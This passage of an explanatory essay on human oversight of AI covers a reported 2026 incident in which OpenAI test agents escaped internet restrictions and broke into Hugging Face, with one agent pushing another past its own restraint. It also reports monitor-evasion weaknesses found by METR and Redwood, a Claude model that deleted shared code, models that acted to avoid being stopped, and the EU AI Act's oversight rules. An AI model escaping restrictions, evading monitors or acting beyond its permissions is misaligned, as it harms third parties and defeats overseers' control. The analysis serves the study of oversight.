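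On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a commentary on the change, argues that people should write the rules and software should check individual actions. This proposal resembles Manheim's dynamic safety envelope, though Anthropic's software uses a language model to interpret its rules and can misjudge them.

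### From May to July at OpenAI

Auto mode at least has a user who started the task and can see the result. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of large numbers of agents, with fewer safeguards than its released products have. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

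Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) traces the core of the attack to 8 July and its peak to 11–13 July. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet and exchange messages without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
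| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity puts an internal service out of action | OpenAI's security team, which does not learn the full cause |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and agents regain internet access the same day | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it | |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity inside OpenAI, which starts stopping the tests | OpenAI's security monitoring |
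| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack | OpenAI, after contact with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to find out that its own agents were responsible, and it found out through a coincidence. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face was faster, ending the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

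OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day of the alert, so the stop command was not the problem. Nearly all the delay came before then. About seven weeks before the alert, people at OpenAI had seen agents doing things they were not supposed to be able to do, but this did not reach the managers who handled the July outage. Those managers repaired the service and let the tests resume without understanding what the agents had been using it for.

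OpenAI had software that scanned agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because the company made it after studying the incident and knew what to look for.

The agents' own restraint failed in at least one case. One agent noted in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and waited. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which the waiting agent treated as permission. This resembles an approval step, which offers no protection if the agent accepts approval from anyone. Some other agents refused to take part.

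OpenAI took even longer to learn of another incident. A portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, was accessed on 18 June, and the company found out only in August, at least 44 days later. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The nine-day delay in July may be one of the shorter ones, since Hugging Face was investigating the same events and had made them public.

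### The pauses and the new monitoring

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

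Before restarting, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. Detectors continuously check the models' internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

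Under OpenAI's rule, staff who are still unsure after half an hour should stop, which reverses the usual burden of proof. In Rennes, by contrast, the investigators kept giving the drug because nobody had established that it was to blame, and Knight's engineers left their router connected while they looked for the fault. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which is a substantial amount. OpenAI's account of the system doesn't give a false-alarm rate, though that rate will largely determine whether staff keep following the rule.

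The two half hours add up to an hour, not counting the time the system takes to detect a problem. According to Willison, the agents gained control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours, so a response within an hour might have limited the damage. A one-hour response is far too slow to stop an agent that deletes a database in a few seconds. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

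OpenAI put similar monitoring into the product for Astra, a more capable model released in September. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may get a request to review the action. When companies run the model through their own software, the task stops instead. The review request again depends on the approver's attention, which the testers' results put in doubt, although people may review rare requests more carefully than routine ones.

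OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called it the second pause in three months. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, described a new offline environment for training and testing.

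During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the restricted environments, and some succeeded. The company fixed the weaknesses they found. It reported no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That wording leaves open whether agents could have reached the internet undetected with more effort.

Monitoring only helps if agents can't switch it off or avoid it. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its released products, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Such a weakness could cause restrictions and monitoring to fail together, since an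 agent skilled enough to escape its restrictions may also be skilled enough to disable the monitoring.

### How far MCAS resembles an AI agent

In online discussions of AI safety, people have drawn two comparisons between MCAS and AI agents. One is that MCAS behaved like an agent that resists correction. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it doesn't interfere when people try to correct it or shut it down. Cruise control switches off when the driver touches the brake, but when the pilots of the 737 MAX trimmed the nose up, MCAS pushed it down again. On this view, a more capable system might also act against its operators to reach its goal.

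The comparison describes the pilots' experience well, but the mechanism was different. MCAS did not represent the pilots, their intentions or the possibility that they might switch it off. It activated repeatedly because of a software reset and a false reading, and the same signals would have activated it with nobody on board.

The crew of Ethiopian 302 used the cutout switches to cut power to the motor that moves the stabilizer. MCAS then sent one more command, but the motor could no longer move, and MCAS had no other way to reach the stabilizer. By contrast, an agent that was resisting correction would look for another way to move the stabilizer, or try to keep the pilots from reaching the switches. In experiments, some AI models have acted to avoid being stopped.

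The limits that Boeing added to MCAS after the crashes work because the software cannot search for a way around them. OpenAI's agents, however, regained internet access on the day the company finished rebuilding the service they had misused, so a limit on an agent has to withstand attempts to get past it.

The other argument is that if MCAS counts as an aligned system, alignment is not enough for safety. Many researchers call an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what people want, and safe if it does not hurt anyone. MCAS did what its designers intended with the information it had, but that information was wrong, and 346 people died.

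There are several objections to using MCAS as an example of an aligned system. MCAS was not AI, though people who defend the example reply that a neural network could have done the same job. Boeing's engineers would also have wanted MCAS to ignore a false reading, so it arguably failed to do what they wanted. And if a system can count as aligned just because it carries out its designers' intentions, a car with faulty brakes could count as aligned too.

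The last objection seems the strongest. The good aims belonged to the people who built MCAS, which had no aims of its own. A broken vane was also a foreseeable fault that Boeing engineers had asked about before the aircraft entered service, though the argument sometimes treats the false reading as bad luck. The crashes are better evidence about design and testing than about the limits of good intentions.

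Anthropic describes cases in its own offices in which Claude was apparently trying to help and went too far, such as deleting shared copies of code after misunderstanding an instruction. A model can do this without a hostile goal if it has a task, too much access and a wrong idea of what the user would accept. An advantage of checking actions as well as motives is that an action can be blocked whatever the reason behind it.

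### What Article 14 requires

European law will require human oversight for some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, education and policing. Companies that develop them must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
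- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support to do it. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, two qualified people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

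These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so it would not have covered most of the agents described above. A general programming agent is not normally high-risk, though an agent that sorts job applications probably is. For the systems it covers, Article 14 requires more than a stop button. The overseer must also understand the system, and most 737 MAX pilots could not understand theirs.

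However, the list does not mention time. UN Regulation 157 specifies how long a car must normally wait for a driver before it begins to stop, but Article 14 leaves the developer to work out whether an overseer has enough time.

### Green's criticism

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued against relying on rules of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies on how governments should use algorithms and compared what they required of overseers with research on how people behave. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. They have trouble judging when an algorithm is wrong, and they often override it when it is right.

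Green also thought the policies could do harm, because a government could adopt a poor algorithm and point to the human overseer as a safeguard. If something went wrong, the blame could fall on the overseer instead of the officials who bought the system or the company that built it. He proposed that agencies first show that the algorithm is suitable and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public then be able to review the decision.

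One reply is that Green's evidence counts only against poor oversight. European data protection authorities had already said in 2017 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone able to change the decision, as *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* notes. The AI Act similarly sets requirements for overseers' training, authority and awareness of automation bias.

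Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, offers a different reply in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of AI* (2023). He accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and proposes safeguards such as making them justify their decisions and having several people decide together. Another reply is that the Act doesn't rely on oversight alone, because it also requires developers to manage risks and make their systems accurate and robust.

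These replies show how Article 14 could work, but they do not provide the evidence Green demands. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and it does not explicitly require anyone to measure the share they do catch. A company can easily document that it told its overseers about automation bias, but if it tests them with planted errors, it may find that they catch only about 13.6%.

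Recent experiments mostly support Green. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Their priorities were part of the problem, and more training on how the system works would not change those.

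The two-person rule still lets most errors through when both reviewers are poor at catching them. If each reviewer catches 13.6% of errors and they work independently, together they catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²). If each catches 80%, together they catch 96%. The second reviewer therefore adds more when the first is already good. The benefit shrinks if both tend to miss the same errors, as the testers and auto mode did.

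Overseers also see only some of a system's mistakes. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* describes an English local authority that used software to predict which older people were likely to fall, so that staff could offer them help. One proposal was for a practitioner to check the list of people the software had flagged. The practitioner could have removed someone who didn't need help, but would not have seen anyone the software had wrongly left off.
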